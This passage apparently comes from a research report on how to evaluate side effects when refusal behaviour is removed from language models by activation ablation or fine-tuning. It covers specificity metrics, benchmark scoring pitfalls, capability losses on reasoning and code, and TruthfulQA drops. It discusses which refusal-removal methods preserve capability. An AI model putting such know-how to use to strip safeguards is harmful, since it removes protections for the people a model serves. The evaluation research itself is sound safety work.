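If the original model's five most likely next tokens are "Seattle", "the", "Washington", "downtown" and "Tacoma", and the edited model's are the same except for "Paris" in place of "Tacoma", top-5 agreement is 4/5. The order of the tokens doesn't matter. Top-1 agreement, averaged over prompts, is the share of prompts on which both models have the same most likely token. This is one minus the flip rate that Felicio measured, but only for the first token of the answer.

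To test the scores, they used MEMIT to insert 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3 8B at once. MEMIT has a constraint that protects other knowledge, and they varied its strength by a factor of 10,000. A good specificity score should get worse as the constraint gets weaker. The table shows constraint strength relative to the usual setting, and all scores except KL are percentages.

| Constraint | Exact match | Old answer likelier than new | KL | Top-1 agreement | Top-5 agreement |
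|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 times | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| 10 times | 23.8 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| Usual | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 74.8 |
| One tenth | 23.1 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 72.3 |
| One hundredth | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 71.8 |

The comparison of answers fell only from 89.3 to 87.1 between the original model and the weakest constraint, while top-1 agreement fell from 100 to 74.1. Exact match rose slightly, which would mean that inserting 2,000 false facts had improved the model's other knowledge.

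Despite its small range in Llama-3, the comparison of answers ordered the six versions almost correctly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.87. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical order through 0 for no relation to −1 for reversed order. The exact-match score had a τ of only 0.20. The comparison was also much more sensitive in other models, falling by 9.4 points over the same sweep in GPT-2 XL and by 17.3 points in Qwen2.5 7B.

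On ZsRE, Llama-3's teacher-forced accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 38.5 to 42.9 percent after editing, while its top-1 agreement fell from 100 to 29.4 percent. The edits may have taught the model to give short answers in the style of the dataset, which would raise its accuracy without adding any knowledge. If so, much of the drop in agreement also came from this change in style.

Top-1 agreement therefore has a problem similar to the one Liu and colleagues found in answer keys. If the original model begins "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and the edited model begins "It is in Seattle", they disagree at the first token although both are right. Top-5 agreement is less strict, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is correct either.

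The sweep also somewhat favors agreement scores. MEMIT's constraint limits how much the edit changes the model's internal activations, so measures of changed output should follow the constraint more closely than measures of retained knowledge do. A 26-point fall in agreement and a 2-point fall in the comparison of answers could both be accurate, because the model could have changed a good deal without losing much knowledge.

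### Do rankings of methods hold across datasets?

A method that protects unrelated knowledge on one dataset should generally do so on another. Liu and colleagues therefore ranked ten editing methods on CounterFact and on ZsRE and compared the two rankings. With scores based on answer keys, the average Kendall's τ between the rankings was 0.10 for Llama-3 8B, 0.11 for GPT-2 XL, and −0.18 for Qwen2.5 7B. With KL and top-k agreement, it was 0.82, 0.62, and 0.72, respectively.

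The figure of 0.10 overstates the instability. It is the average of 0.28 for exact match and −0.09 for a pair of rankings based on different tests. In that pair, the CounterFact ranking is based on comparing old and new answers, while the ZsRE ranking is based on teacher-forced accuracy. Exact match uses the same test for both rankings, and its 0.28 is still far below 0.82. The rankings also include the unedited model, which always comes first on agreement with itself. Without it, the published scores give averages of about 0.12 and 0.77, so the conclusion still holds.

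A stable score could still measure the wrong thing, so the results for individual methods are stronger evidence in favor of agreement. After edits with a method called RLEdit, Llama-3's top-1 agreement on ZsRE was 1.65 percent, so the first token of almost every answer had changed. On CounterFact, the same method reduced the comparison of answers to 49.2 percent, about what guessing would give. Yet teacher-forced accuracy on ZsRE fell only from 38.6 to 36.7 percent, which gave little sign of a very large change in the model.

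Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores use only the distribution at the end of the question, so the scores don't measure later parts of the answer or account for valid alternative continuations. They also acknowledge that the strength of the constraint is an imperfect standard, because it doesn't by itself determine how specific an edit is.

The limit to a single position matters especially for refusal removal. Among Young's edits, first-token KL, which is measured at the same position, predicted lost capability less well than teacher-forced divergence over whole answers. Evaluators can also extend top-k agreement to whole answers by comparing the two models at every token of the original model's answer. Teacher forcing is appropriate for measuring how much the model has changed, but measuring its ability requires the edited model to write its own answers.

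### From facts to refusals

Efficacy and generalization apply fairly easily to refusal removal. Efficacy is the fall in refusals on the kind of harmful request used to make the edit, and generalization is the fall on other topics, wordings and formats. The edited Llama-2 70B complied with most harmful requests only when its system prompt was absent, so it had reasonable efficacy without the prompt but generalized poorly to requests with it.

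Specificity is harder to transfer because refusal is a broad behavior without the clear boundary that a fact has. An edit to Pierre Curie's field of work covers every way of asking about his field and no questions about Millikan's. With refusal, one developer may treat a request for a stranger's address as harmful, while another may treat it as a privacy matter that the edit should not affect. Evaluators therefore have to define what the removal should cover.

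The choice of which prompts count as in scope can determine the result. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 unrelated tasks and 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous, all of which the original model refused. The edited model gives the same answer as the original on 98 of the unrelated tasks and now answers 40 of the 50 requests. If the evaluator counts those requests as out of scope, agreement with the original model is (98 + 10)/150, or 72 percent. If the edit was meant to remove these needless refusals, the requests are in scope, and agreement on the 100 unrelated tasks is 98 percent. An evaluator who chooses the scope after seeing the results could report either figure.

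An edited fact has a single replacement, such as "medicine" for "physics", but a model can comply with a request in many ways, so there is also no single new answer to compare with the old one. The neighborhood score therefore works only for tasks with fixed options, such as labeling a request "harmful" or "harmless". For other tasks, a person or a judge model has to read complete answers and decide whether each one complies, declines or admits ignorance.

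### A proposed test set

The table below is a proposal, not an established benchmark. It combines the tests above with the kinds of refusal and side effects researchers have described. It assumes that the removal should affect only refusals of harmful requests and needless refusals. Residual refusal on harmful requests is a separate measurement.

| Test prompts | What should change | What should not change | Score |
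|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program | Needless refusals become answers | The quality of answers the original already gave | Refusal rate of each model; accuracy on prompts that both answered |
| Questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, such as what a stranger had for breakfast | Nothing | The model admits that it doesn't know | Agreement with the original on whether to answer |
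| Privacy limits, such as a request for a private person's home address | Nothing under this scope | The model declines | Agreement with the original on whether to answer |
| Recognition of harm, such as labeling requests or judging whether two medicines are dangerous together | Nothing | Correct labels and warnings | Accuracy against expert labels; difference in probability between the right and wrong label |
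| Unrelated tasks, such as recipes, translation and sums | Nothing | Correct results and, as far as possible, the same wording | Accuracy of complete answers; top-k agreement or KL at every token |

Agreement between the original and edited models on whether to answer needs to be broken down by direction, because the overall rate cannot distinguish an edit that weakens privacy limits from one that merely shifts borderline decisions. Suppose the original model declines 90 of 100 privacy requests. If the edited model declines 80 of those 90 and none of the other 10, agreement is 90 percent and all 10 changes are lost refusals. If it instead declines 85 of the 90 and 5 of the other 10, agreement is still 90 percent, but the total number of refusals is unchanged.

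A change in the second or third row isn't necessarily a loss of ability. A model that starts making up what a stranger ate for breakfast may still be able to tell what it doesn't know, and one that starts giving out addresses has lost a restriction. The row on recognizing harm tests an ability directly, because the model can label a request correctly without refusing anything. It can also help settle whether the direction that Arditi and colleagues removed encodes danger or refusal. If the edited model gets worse at labeling harm but not at other labeling tasks, the edit has probably damaged its representation of harm as well as its tendency to refuse.

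The probability difference in that row can give an earlier warning than accuracy. If the probability of the right label falls from 0.95 to 0.60 and that of the wrong label rises from 0.05 to 0.40, accuracy stays the same, but the difference falls from 0.90 to 0.20. The model might then choose the wrong label on a slightly harder question.

The unrelated tasks should appear both alone and after a harmful question, as in CounterFact+. The earlier text must be identical for both models, including a fixed, neutral reply to the harmful question. If each model wrote its own reply, the original would usually refuse and the edited model would comply, so they would start the unrelated task from different conversations. With identical text, the original model's drop in accuracy between the two settings shows how much of the edited model's drop is due to the added text.

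Each of the five rows needs its own result, because an average dominated by a large set of unrelated tasks would hide a loss on a smaller set, such as the tests of harm recognition.

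## Benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding

Evaluators usually test models on tasks unrelated to safety behavior with public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers or automatic checks. They run the original and edited models on the same questions and subtract one score from the other. A benchmark score measures how often the model still gets the right answer, while perplexity and KL divergence measure how its probabilities have changed. When the task is to write a solution or a program, the model also builds on its own earlier output, so an early mistake can ruin the rest, as in ordinary use.

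A benchmark score depends on how the evaluator runs the test as well as on the model. Some testing choices can hide a real loss of ability, and others can lower the score for reasons unrelated to ability.

### Multiple choice or written answers

For many multiple-choice benchmarks, the software computes the log-probability of each option and takes the most likely one as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This takes little compute and avoids answers that are too long or badly formatted. But it tests only a single comparison per question, so it can't reveal damage that builds up over many steps.

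Guessing also makes losses look smaller. If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k)/4.

If k is the share of four-option questions a model can answer without guessing, and it guesses the rest at random, a fall in k from 0.60 to 0.50 lowers its expected score from 70 to 62.5 percent. The score therefore drops by only 7.5 points when knowledge drops by 10. Guessing rarely helps with written answers, but the evaluator then has to set a length limit and decide how software will find the result in each answer.

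### Answer length and reasoning mode

Evaluation software cuts off an answer at a set number of tokens. If the model hasn't stated its result by then, the answer usually counts as wrong. Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics questions in GSM8K, changing only this limit.

| Token limit | Answers cut off (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1 | 4.9 |
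| 256 | 59.2 | 51.6 |
| 512 | 3.0 | 92.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.2 | 93.2 |

A tight output limit affects the comparison between the original and edited models if the edit makes answers longer. For example, if the original model finished 97 percent of its answers, the edited one finished 90 percent, and each got 95 percent of its finished answers right, they would score 92 and 85.5 percent. Most of that gap would disappear under a higher limit. Longer answers are a realistic side effect, as *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports that edited Gemma and Qwen models justified their decisions at greater length than the originals did.

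The problem is worse for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. With reasoning on and a 256-token limit, Verma's model used every token on reasoning, never reached its answer and scored 8.4 percent. Turning reasoning off avoids this, but then the test no longer measures the model's ability to reason at length. To measure the edited model's best performance, an evaluator has to leave reasoning on and set a limit that both models rarely reach.

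Leaving unfinished answers out inflates the score, because models tend to write most on the hardest problems. It is better to raise the length limit until few answers reach it, count those that still do as wrong, and report how many there were. A higher limit also helps to distinguish answers that were merely long, and will now finish, from those stuck in a loop. A model that loops has lost some of its ability.

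Empty answers can also make the original model look less capable than its edited version. In *Willing but Unable*, an unedited programming model scored 0 percent for valid code on two sets of harmful requests, while its edited version scored 95 and 96.7 percent. The original had refused and produced no code to check, so the difference measures compliance. Evaluations should report the number of refusals, empty answers and unfinished answers alongside the score.

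### Finding the answer in the text

Software also has to extract the final answer from what the model wrote. Verma scored the same stored GSM8K answers with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the text gave a score of 90.4 percent, requiring a number after a fixed marker gave 87.9 percent, and searching for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.6 percent.

If the original and edited models format their answers the same way, a poor scoring rule lowers both scores but may leave the difference between them roughly unchanged. If the edit changes how the model presents its answers, the same rule can produce a false loss. The evaluator can check for this with little extra work by storing the answers and scoring them again with a second rule. If the loss disappears, the change in format caused it.

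Coding benchmarks have similar problems. Young had to repair the software that extracted programs from answers to MBPP, the test of basic Python tasks, and then rescore the stored answers. Verma cites a survey in which one reasoning model's GSM8K scores differed by up to 16.6 points across five programs for running the model, with the weights unchanged. Comparing a modified model's score with the developer's published score for the original is therefore unreliable, and the evaluator has to run both models in the same way.

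Another such choice is whether to use the chat format, which Arditi and colleagues left out of their benchmark runs. In their results for the unedited Gemma models, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 44.9 percent on a sample of HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, while the 2-billion-parameter version scored 55.2 percent. The larger model probably scored lower because it performs badly without its usual format, not because it is worse at common sense. A test that understates the original model's ability may also miss how the edit affected the model in normal use.

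### The 2024 results on short questions

Much of the belief that removing refusals is harmless to a model's capabilities comes from a benchmark table that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. The summary below is calculated from their figures for all 13 models and leaves out the truthfulness test. ARC consists of school science questions, and in WinoGrande the model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence.

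| Test | Average change (points) | Range | Models that lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sample) | 0.0 | −2.5 to +3.2 | 7 of 13 |
| WinoGrande | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 | 8 of 13 |
| ARC | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 | 9 of 13 |
| MMLU | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 | 9 of 13 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 | 10 of 13 |

These are small changes. Arditi and colleagues reported that every edited model except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B scored within the 99 percent confidence interval of the original's score. Qwen 7B's scores fell significantly on MMLU and GSM8K, and Yi 34B's fell significantly on MMLU and WinoGrande. This criterion is lenient, however. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so its 99 percent interval extends about 2 to 3.5 points either side of the score, and a real loss of 2 points could easily fall inside it.

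GSM8K is the only test in the table that normally requires a written solution, and it shows the largest average loss. But Qwen 7B accounts for more than half of that average. Without that model, the average loss on GSM8K is 0.3 points, about the same as on ARC and WinoGrande. The table is therefore only weak evidence that removing safety behavior harms written reasoning more than the ability to recognize the right option. It includes no programming test and no problems that take more than a few steps to solve.

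### School mathematics under different methods

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), which preceded the study of 42 edited models, compared several ways of removing refusals. Young applied three methods to each of the three models that had scores from before the edit. One method searches automatically through many candidate edits, while the other two, called A and B here, each make a single pass. The table shows the changes in score, in points.

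| Model | Method | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | Search | −0.5 | −0.2 | −4.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Single pass A | −0.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Single pass B | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Search | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Single pass A | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Single pass B | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | Search | −1.6 | −1.5 | −18.8 |
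| Yi-1.5-9B | Single pass A | −0.7 | −0.8 | +1.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | Single pass B | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The standard error of a GSM8K score was about 1.3 points, so the gain of 1.5 could easily be noise, but Yi-1.5-9B's loss of 18.8 points, from 70.9 to 52.1 percent, is too large to be noise. The same model's MMLU and HellaSwag scores fell by only about 1.5 points each, so the removal would have seemed nearly harmless if the edited model had been tested on those two benchmarks alone.

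Some of the loss may come from formatting. Young used strict answer matching, which marks a correct answer as wrong if it isn't in the expected format. Verma's experiment shows that extraction rules can produce differences of this size, although the strict rule there lowered the score by only 2.5 points compared with taking the last number. Rescoring the stored answers with a more tolerant rule could settle the question.

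Young suggests that the mechanisms for refusal and mathematics may overlap, but a bad edit by the search method is a more likely explanation for Yi's loss in mathematics. If removing refusal had to damage mathematics, the single-pass edits should have damaged Yi's mathematics too, and they did not. It is hard to be sure, because the main results give remaining refusals only for the search method, which left Yi refusing 25 of 100 harmful requests. If the single-pass edits removed fewer refusals, their smaller losses are less impressive.

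First-token KL divergence again predicted the damage poorly. Under the search method, the edited Mistral had a higher KL than the edited Yi (0.317 compared with 0.248) but lost almost nothing on GSM8K. DeepSeek lost 4.5 points even though its KL was by far the lowest, at 0.043.

### Competition mathematics and graduate science

The hardest tests in this literature come from *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, by Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi. They applied refusal-direction ablation to four open models that reason before answering: Qwen3-8B, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The ablation reduced the share of refused or unfinished answers from between 30 and 93 percent, depending on the model, to less than 8 percent on 487 held-out prompts, some clearly harmful and others borderline.

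The edited models then took three benchmarks of difficult reasoning:

- AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, with 30 problems;
- GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions;
- BIG-Bench Extra Hard in its "Mini" version, 460 puzzles and reasoning problems of many kinds.

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the edited model scored lower than the original, typically by 5 to 30 percent of the original's score. A 20 percent loss, for example, would lower a score of 60 percent to 48 percent.

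The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single score. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more of the twelve would fall about 2 percent of the time. That figure is somewhat too low because three scores from the same edited model are not independent, but chance alone is still an unlikely explanation.

The size of the loss is much less certain. Each AIME problem counts for 3.3 points, so for a model that starts at 60 percent, the reported range is a loss of one to five or six problems. On GPQA Diamond, a single run of a model that scores 60 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 5 percent relative loss, or 3 points, is within the noise, but a loss of 18 points is not. Relative figures can also make small changes look large. If a model scores 10 percent on the puzzle benchmark, a 30 percent relative loss is 14 questions out of 460.

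### Do short questions hide losses?

Taken in order of difficulty, these studies seem to show a simple pattern. Scores on short knowledge questions barely change, school mathematics sometimes suffers, and long reasoning usually does. There is a plausible mechanism. If an edit gives each step of a solution an extra chance δ of going irreparably wrong, then over n steps the share of previously correct solutions that it spoils is

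1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

If δ is 0.2 percent, the edit causes errors in 0.2 percent of one-step answers, 2 percent of ten-step answers and 18 percent of hundred-step answers. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that reasons at length can notice and correct mistakes.

This pattern is hard to establish because the studies differ in their models and edits as well as their tests. The reasoning study did not run a short knowledge test, such as MMLU, on its edited models. Those models might have lost 10 percent on MMLU too, in which case problem length would not explain the loss. A fair test needs to include short and long tasks on the same edited model.

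In Young's 2025 results, GSM8K scores fell by more than MMLU scores in six of the nine edited models. The difference was large only for the Yi and DeepSeek models edited with the search method. In the other seven, the changes in both scores were small enough to be noise.

The best evidence on code is in Young's later study. Across 20 edits of five of the larger models, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K scores fell by less than 0.2 points on average, while scores on the two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, each fell by about 2. One edited OLMo-2 model lost 13.2 points on MBPP, but only 0.2 on GSM8K and 0.3 on MMLU-Pro. However, all four edited versions of a sixth model, the newer Olmo-3.1, gained on HumanEval. A model can therefore keep its knowledge and school mathematics scores and still get worse at programming, but such a loss is far from universal.

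Jailbreaks provide related evidence. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each of five benchmarks depends on reasoning by comparing scores with and without it. Reasoning added 25 points on GPQA Diamond and 1 point on a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Jailbroken models lost 21.8 percent of their score on the first and 12.0 percent on the second. Zhu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and larger losses only suggestive, because the five benchmarks also differ in subject and question length.

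Several other explanations could account for some of the losses on hard tasks:

- **Small test sets.** The hardest benchmarks are also among the smallest, so they produce the largest chance differences. This can explain big swings in single scores, but not why ten of twelve went down.
- **Unfinished answers.** For the kind of edit that Yamaguchi and colleagues used in their benchmark runs, the share of unfinished answers to harmful prompts rose from between 0.3 and 2.4 percent to between 2.4 and 4.1 percent. An increase that small could not produce a 30 percent loss. But competition problems need longer reasoning than those prompts, so the increase may have been larger there.
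- **Changed answer format.** This could affect any test with written answers, and rescoring with a second rule would reveal it.
- **Poor edits.** Another version of the edit left 40 percent of gpt-oss's answers to harmful prompts unfinished, and some of its reasoning ran in endless loops or turned into gibberish. The version chosen for the benchmarks was gentler, but a still gentler one may exist.

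Testing both models on the same questions, with reasoning on and with it off, would separate most of these possibilities, because only the length of the work would change. If the edited model falls behind only when it reasons at length, the damage probably builds up over steps. If it falls behind equally in both settings, it has more likely lost knowledge or become worse at understanding the questions. Repeating the test on a model with a random direction removed would show whether the loss comes from removing refusal in particular.

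A stable MMLU score is not a reason to expect stable scores on long reasoning or code. Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence for this practical rule is stronger than the evidence for the mechanism.

### Agents, long documents and fine-tuning

Many people now use models as agents that carry out tasks over dozens or hundreds of steps, with tools and files. If errors build up over steps, the largest performance losses should appear in these tasks, but there is very little evidence. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that a selection of jailbreaks cut performance on one agentic task by 40 percent on average. They used a version of Claude Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse, so the loss came from working under the jailbreak text and not from refusals. A permanent edit adds no such text, so the loss it causes could be quite different.

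This literature appears to include no tests on long documents. Young's 2025 paper lists long-context coherence among the abilities its three benchmarks may fail to capture. An edit that slightly impairs a model's ability to find earlier text could have little effect on its answer to a two-line question but a large effect on its answer to a question about page 3 of a 200-page report.

Nearly all the benchmark results above concern edits that remove or alter directions in a model's activations. Fine-tuning may affect capability differently because it can repair damage as well as cause it. OpenAI's fine-tuned, non-refusing version of gpt-oss kept its ability on GPQA, whereas ablation usually lowered scores on hard reasoning tests. Removing refusals therefore need not reduce a model's ability to answer hard science questions. However, OpenAI had far more resources than most people who alter models,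 so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning does less damage in general.

Arditi and colleagues cite earlier fine-tuning studies that also found little loss of general ability. But they compared their own fine-tuned Llama-3 8B with the other methods only on refusals and text-prediction losses. Testing fine-tuning and ablation on the same model, at the same level of residual refusal, with hard reasoning and programming tasks would be more useful than another set of MMLU scores.

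### How an average conceals a loss

An average hid a small loss in the edited Yi 34B, and it hides a much larger one in the edited Yi-1.5-9B. Its changes were −1.56 points on MMLU, −1.54 on HellaSwag and −18.81 on GSM8K, so

average change = (−1.56 − 1.54 − 18.81)/3 = −7.30 points.

The model did slightly worse on two benchmarks and lost more than a quarter of its score on the third, mathematics. The average loss of 7.3 points makes it look moderately worse at everything, but no benchmark fell by close to that amount. If the evaluator had added seven tests on which nothing changed, the average loss would have been 2.2 points, even though the model would have been just as bad at mathematics.

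Averaging over models also hides variation. The search method's mean loss on GSM8K was 7.8 points, but the losses on the three models were 0.2, 4.5 and 18.8. These separate figures are more useful than the mean to someone about to use the method on a fourth model, because they show that the outcome is unpredictable.

Short knowledge tests are also easy to run and numerous, so a typical average includes several of them for each test of long reasoning or code. This gives the most weight to the tests that seem least likely to detect damage. Evaluators should report every score and highlight the largest loss. The largest of many differences is partly due to chance, so they should repeat that test before drawing conclusions from it.

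### A minimal benchmark set

The set below is a proposal based on the losses that these studies found and the ones they could have missed.

| Test | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge, short answers | MMLU-Pro | Shows loss of stored knowledge and allows comparison with earlier studies |
| Written mathematics of moderate length | GSM8K for weaker models, harder problems for stronger ones | Has revealed large losses that knowledge tests missed |
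| Long reasoning, with reasoning turned on | GPQA Diamond and several years of AIME | Gives small errors many steps in which to build up |
| Programs that software runs and checks | HumanEval and MBPP | Has shown losses while knowledge and mathematics stayed stable |
| Instructions that software can check | IFEval | Shows whether the edit changed how well the model keeps to a required format |
| A long task with tools or long documents | One that matches the intended use | Covers the conditions with the least published evidence |

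A model's result on one benchmark cannot stand in for its result on another. The edited OLMo-2 model kept its mathematical ability but lost much of its programming ability, while the Yi 34B model edited by Arditi and colleagues scored lower on knowledge and slightly higher on mathematics.

The tests also need to be the right difficulty for the original model. Before any edit, Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.2 percent on GSM8K and 97.6 percent on HumanEval. A model that answers nearly every question correctly usually has a wide margin between the right answer and the next best, so moderate damage changes few of its answers. If the model solves almost nothing, its score can't fall much. Questions that the original model gets right about half the time are the most sensitive to damage, but their results also vary the most by chance, so the evaluator needs more of them.

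For a company that uses a non-refusing model as a stand-in, the long tasks matter most, because dangerous-capability tests often require many steps.

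## Telling a lost ability from a changed disposition

When an edited model scores lower on a benchmark, it may have lost the ability to answer correctly, or it may still have that ability but tend to answer differently. An ability is what a model can do with the best reasonable prompting, while a disposition is what it tends to do when simply asked.

Suppose an edited model answers that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Its benchmark score falls by the same amount whether it has lost an ability or only its disposition has changed. It has lost the ability if it still answers wrongly however the question is worded, even with worked examples and room to reason. If it answers correctly when the user asks for the medical evidence, only its disposition has changed.

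A user who just types in a question gets a wrong answer whether the model has lost the relevant knowledge or has only become disposed to answer badly. A skilled user can often get around a bad disposition by changing the prompt, but prompting can't restore lost knowledge.

### What TruthfulQA measures

The best-documented case is TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test on which the models edited by Arditi and colleagues lost points. It has 817 questions about subjects on which many people hold false beliefs, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. In the multiple-choice version that Wollschläger and colleagues used, software computes how probable the model finds each of several true and false answers. The score for a question is

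score = Σ P(true answers) / [Σ P(true answers) + Σ P(false answers)].

If the true answers have a total probability of 0.05 and the false ones 0.03, the score is 62.5 percent. If an edit raises the total for the false answers to 0.04, the score falls to 55.6 percent, although the true answers are still more probable. So a lower average doesn't necessarily mean that the model now chooses falsehoods it used to reject.

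The test also has a known weakness. The false answers to a question are often variations on one misconception, so a reader can often pick out the true one from the options alone. An updated version of the test has only two options per question, which removes that clue. Style can still affect scores, because many true answers are cautious denials and many false ones are confident claims. Safety training may make a model favor cautious wording, and removing refusals may undo that preference without changing what the model knows.

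When models write their own answers, TruthfulQA counts a non-answer as truthful because it asserts nothing false. Suppose the original model declines 20 of 100 questions and gets 16 of the other 80 wrong, for a score of 84 percent. An edited model that answers all 100 with the same error rate gets 20 wrong and scores 80 percent, 4 points lower only because it answers more questions.

### The same drop in study after study

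All 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited scored lower on TruthfulQA than their originals. The average loss was 3.2 points, compared with less than a point on each of the other benchmarks. They explain this by saying that the test "veers close to the territory of refusal", with categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. For example, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise of a test question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, while the edited version responded quite differently. If they are right, the losses should be concentrated in the sensitive categories, which researchers could check by comparing scores by category.

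Later studies found the same drop in other models. Wollschläger and colleagues tested seven models, using the chat format that Arditi and colleagues had left out. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) tested two, and *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) tested six. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026) applied a different kind of activation edit to one model.

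| Study | Models | Average change (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 |
| Wollschläger and colleagues, standard direction | 7 | −5.6 | −8.3 to −3.0 |
| Wollschläger and colleagues, direction chosen to limit side effects | 7 | −3.1 | −4.4 to −1.8 |
| Kabir and Tiganj | 2 | −3.5 | −4.2 to −2.7 |
| Halloran | 6 | −3.6 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Nanfack and colleagues | 1 | −2.2 | – |

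A sixth study, *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), reports a loss of 7.1 points, while MMLU, HellaSwag and IFEval changed by at most one point. Every edit in these studies lowered the score, so the drop is real, though a loss of one or two points in a single model could be noise.

The size of the loss is harder to predict. In all five model families that Arditi and colleagues tested, larger models lost less. But among the Qwen2.5 models that Wollschläger and colleagues edited in the standard way, the largest lost the most. Results also differ between studies of the same original model, with Qwen2.5-7B losing 4.4 points in one and 2.7 in another.

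The direction chosen to limit side effects removed refusals about as well as the standard one but cut the average loss from 5.6 to 3.1 points, so nearly half of the original loss was avoidable.

Adding safety training has the opposite effect to removing refusals. In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), further safety training raised the TruthfulQA scores of four models by 9 to 14 points and changed their scores on four other benchmarks by at most 4 points. The training probably made the models less willing to endorse popular misconceptions, rather than teaching them that many facts about them. This suggests that removing refusals can make models more willing to endorse misconceptions.

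This reasoning works only if other scores hold steady. Kabir and Tiganj also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples, and its TruthfulQA score fell by 13.6 points. But its school mathematics score fell from 76.9 to 2.4 percent, so the model had plainly lost abilities. The model that Nanfack and colleagues edited lost 6.6 points in mathematics, three times its loss on TruthfulQA, so its lower truthfulness score could also be part of a wider decline.

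### Reading truth from a model's activations

Researchers can look for knowledge inside a model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. They feed in statements such as "Iron is a metal" and "Iron is a gas", record the activations h for each, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. They then test the probe on statements about other subjects.

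To investigate the TruthfulQA drop, an evaluator could fit one probe to the original model and another to the edited one. If both probes work equally well, the edited model still represents the difference between true and false, and a changed disposition is the likelier explanation for its lower score. If the second probe does worse, the edit has probably destroyed some of that information or made it harder to extract. None of the six studies appears to include this comparison.

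Equal probe accuracy is fairly weak evidence that the model kept the ability, however. Ablation removes one direction out of thousands, and a newly fitted probe can use whatever remains. The rest of the model has not been refitted, so it may be unable to use information that the probe can still find. Applying the original model's probe to the edited model avoids the refitting, but that probe could fail merely because the edit shifted the activations.

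A probe can also detect refusal instead of knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B would answer factual questions correctly, with refusals counted as wrong answers. On one set of questions, 62.9 percent of which the model refused, the probe beat predictions based on the question's text alone by 24.9 points. Leaving out the refusals reduced that advantage to 20.8 points, so about a sixth of it came from detecting refusal. Removing refusal behavior from a model could therefore weaken such a probe without removing any knowledge. To avoid this, evaluators should fit probes only to statements or to questions that both the original and the modified model answered.

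*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) identifies a direction common to refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge. Removing this direction might make a model output a guess where it used to output "I don't know." Its answers would then be less truthful, even though the edit removed no knowledge.

### Recovering the score by prompting

If better prompting closes the gap between the two models, the edited model still has the ability. Both models need the same prompt, because a good prompt may help the original too. Suppose the original scores 55 percent and the edited model 51. With an instruction to weigh the evidence first, they score 62 and 61. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 1, so most of the loss came from a changed disposition. Comparing the edited model's 61 with the original's 55 would have wrongly suggested that the edit improved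 the model.

The popular answer on TruthfulQA is always false, so an instruction to be skeptical would raise the score of even a model that doubts every popular belief, true or false. The evaluator should add questions on which the popular belief is correct, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. If prompting doesn't restore the score, the model may have lost the ability, or the prompt may not have been good enough.

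To test whether models could still recognize harm, Kabir and Tiganj asked them to reflect on safety standards before responding to harmful requests, and scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. Some of the models had been trained to comply by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers instead of supplying examples. Their average scores fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama, so these models could evidently still act on safety standards. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that models fine-tuned on harmful examples barely responded to the instruction, but only Qwen's figures support this. The fine-tuned Llama's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, about as much as the score of the Llama trained by reinforcement learning.

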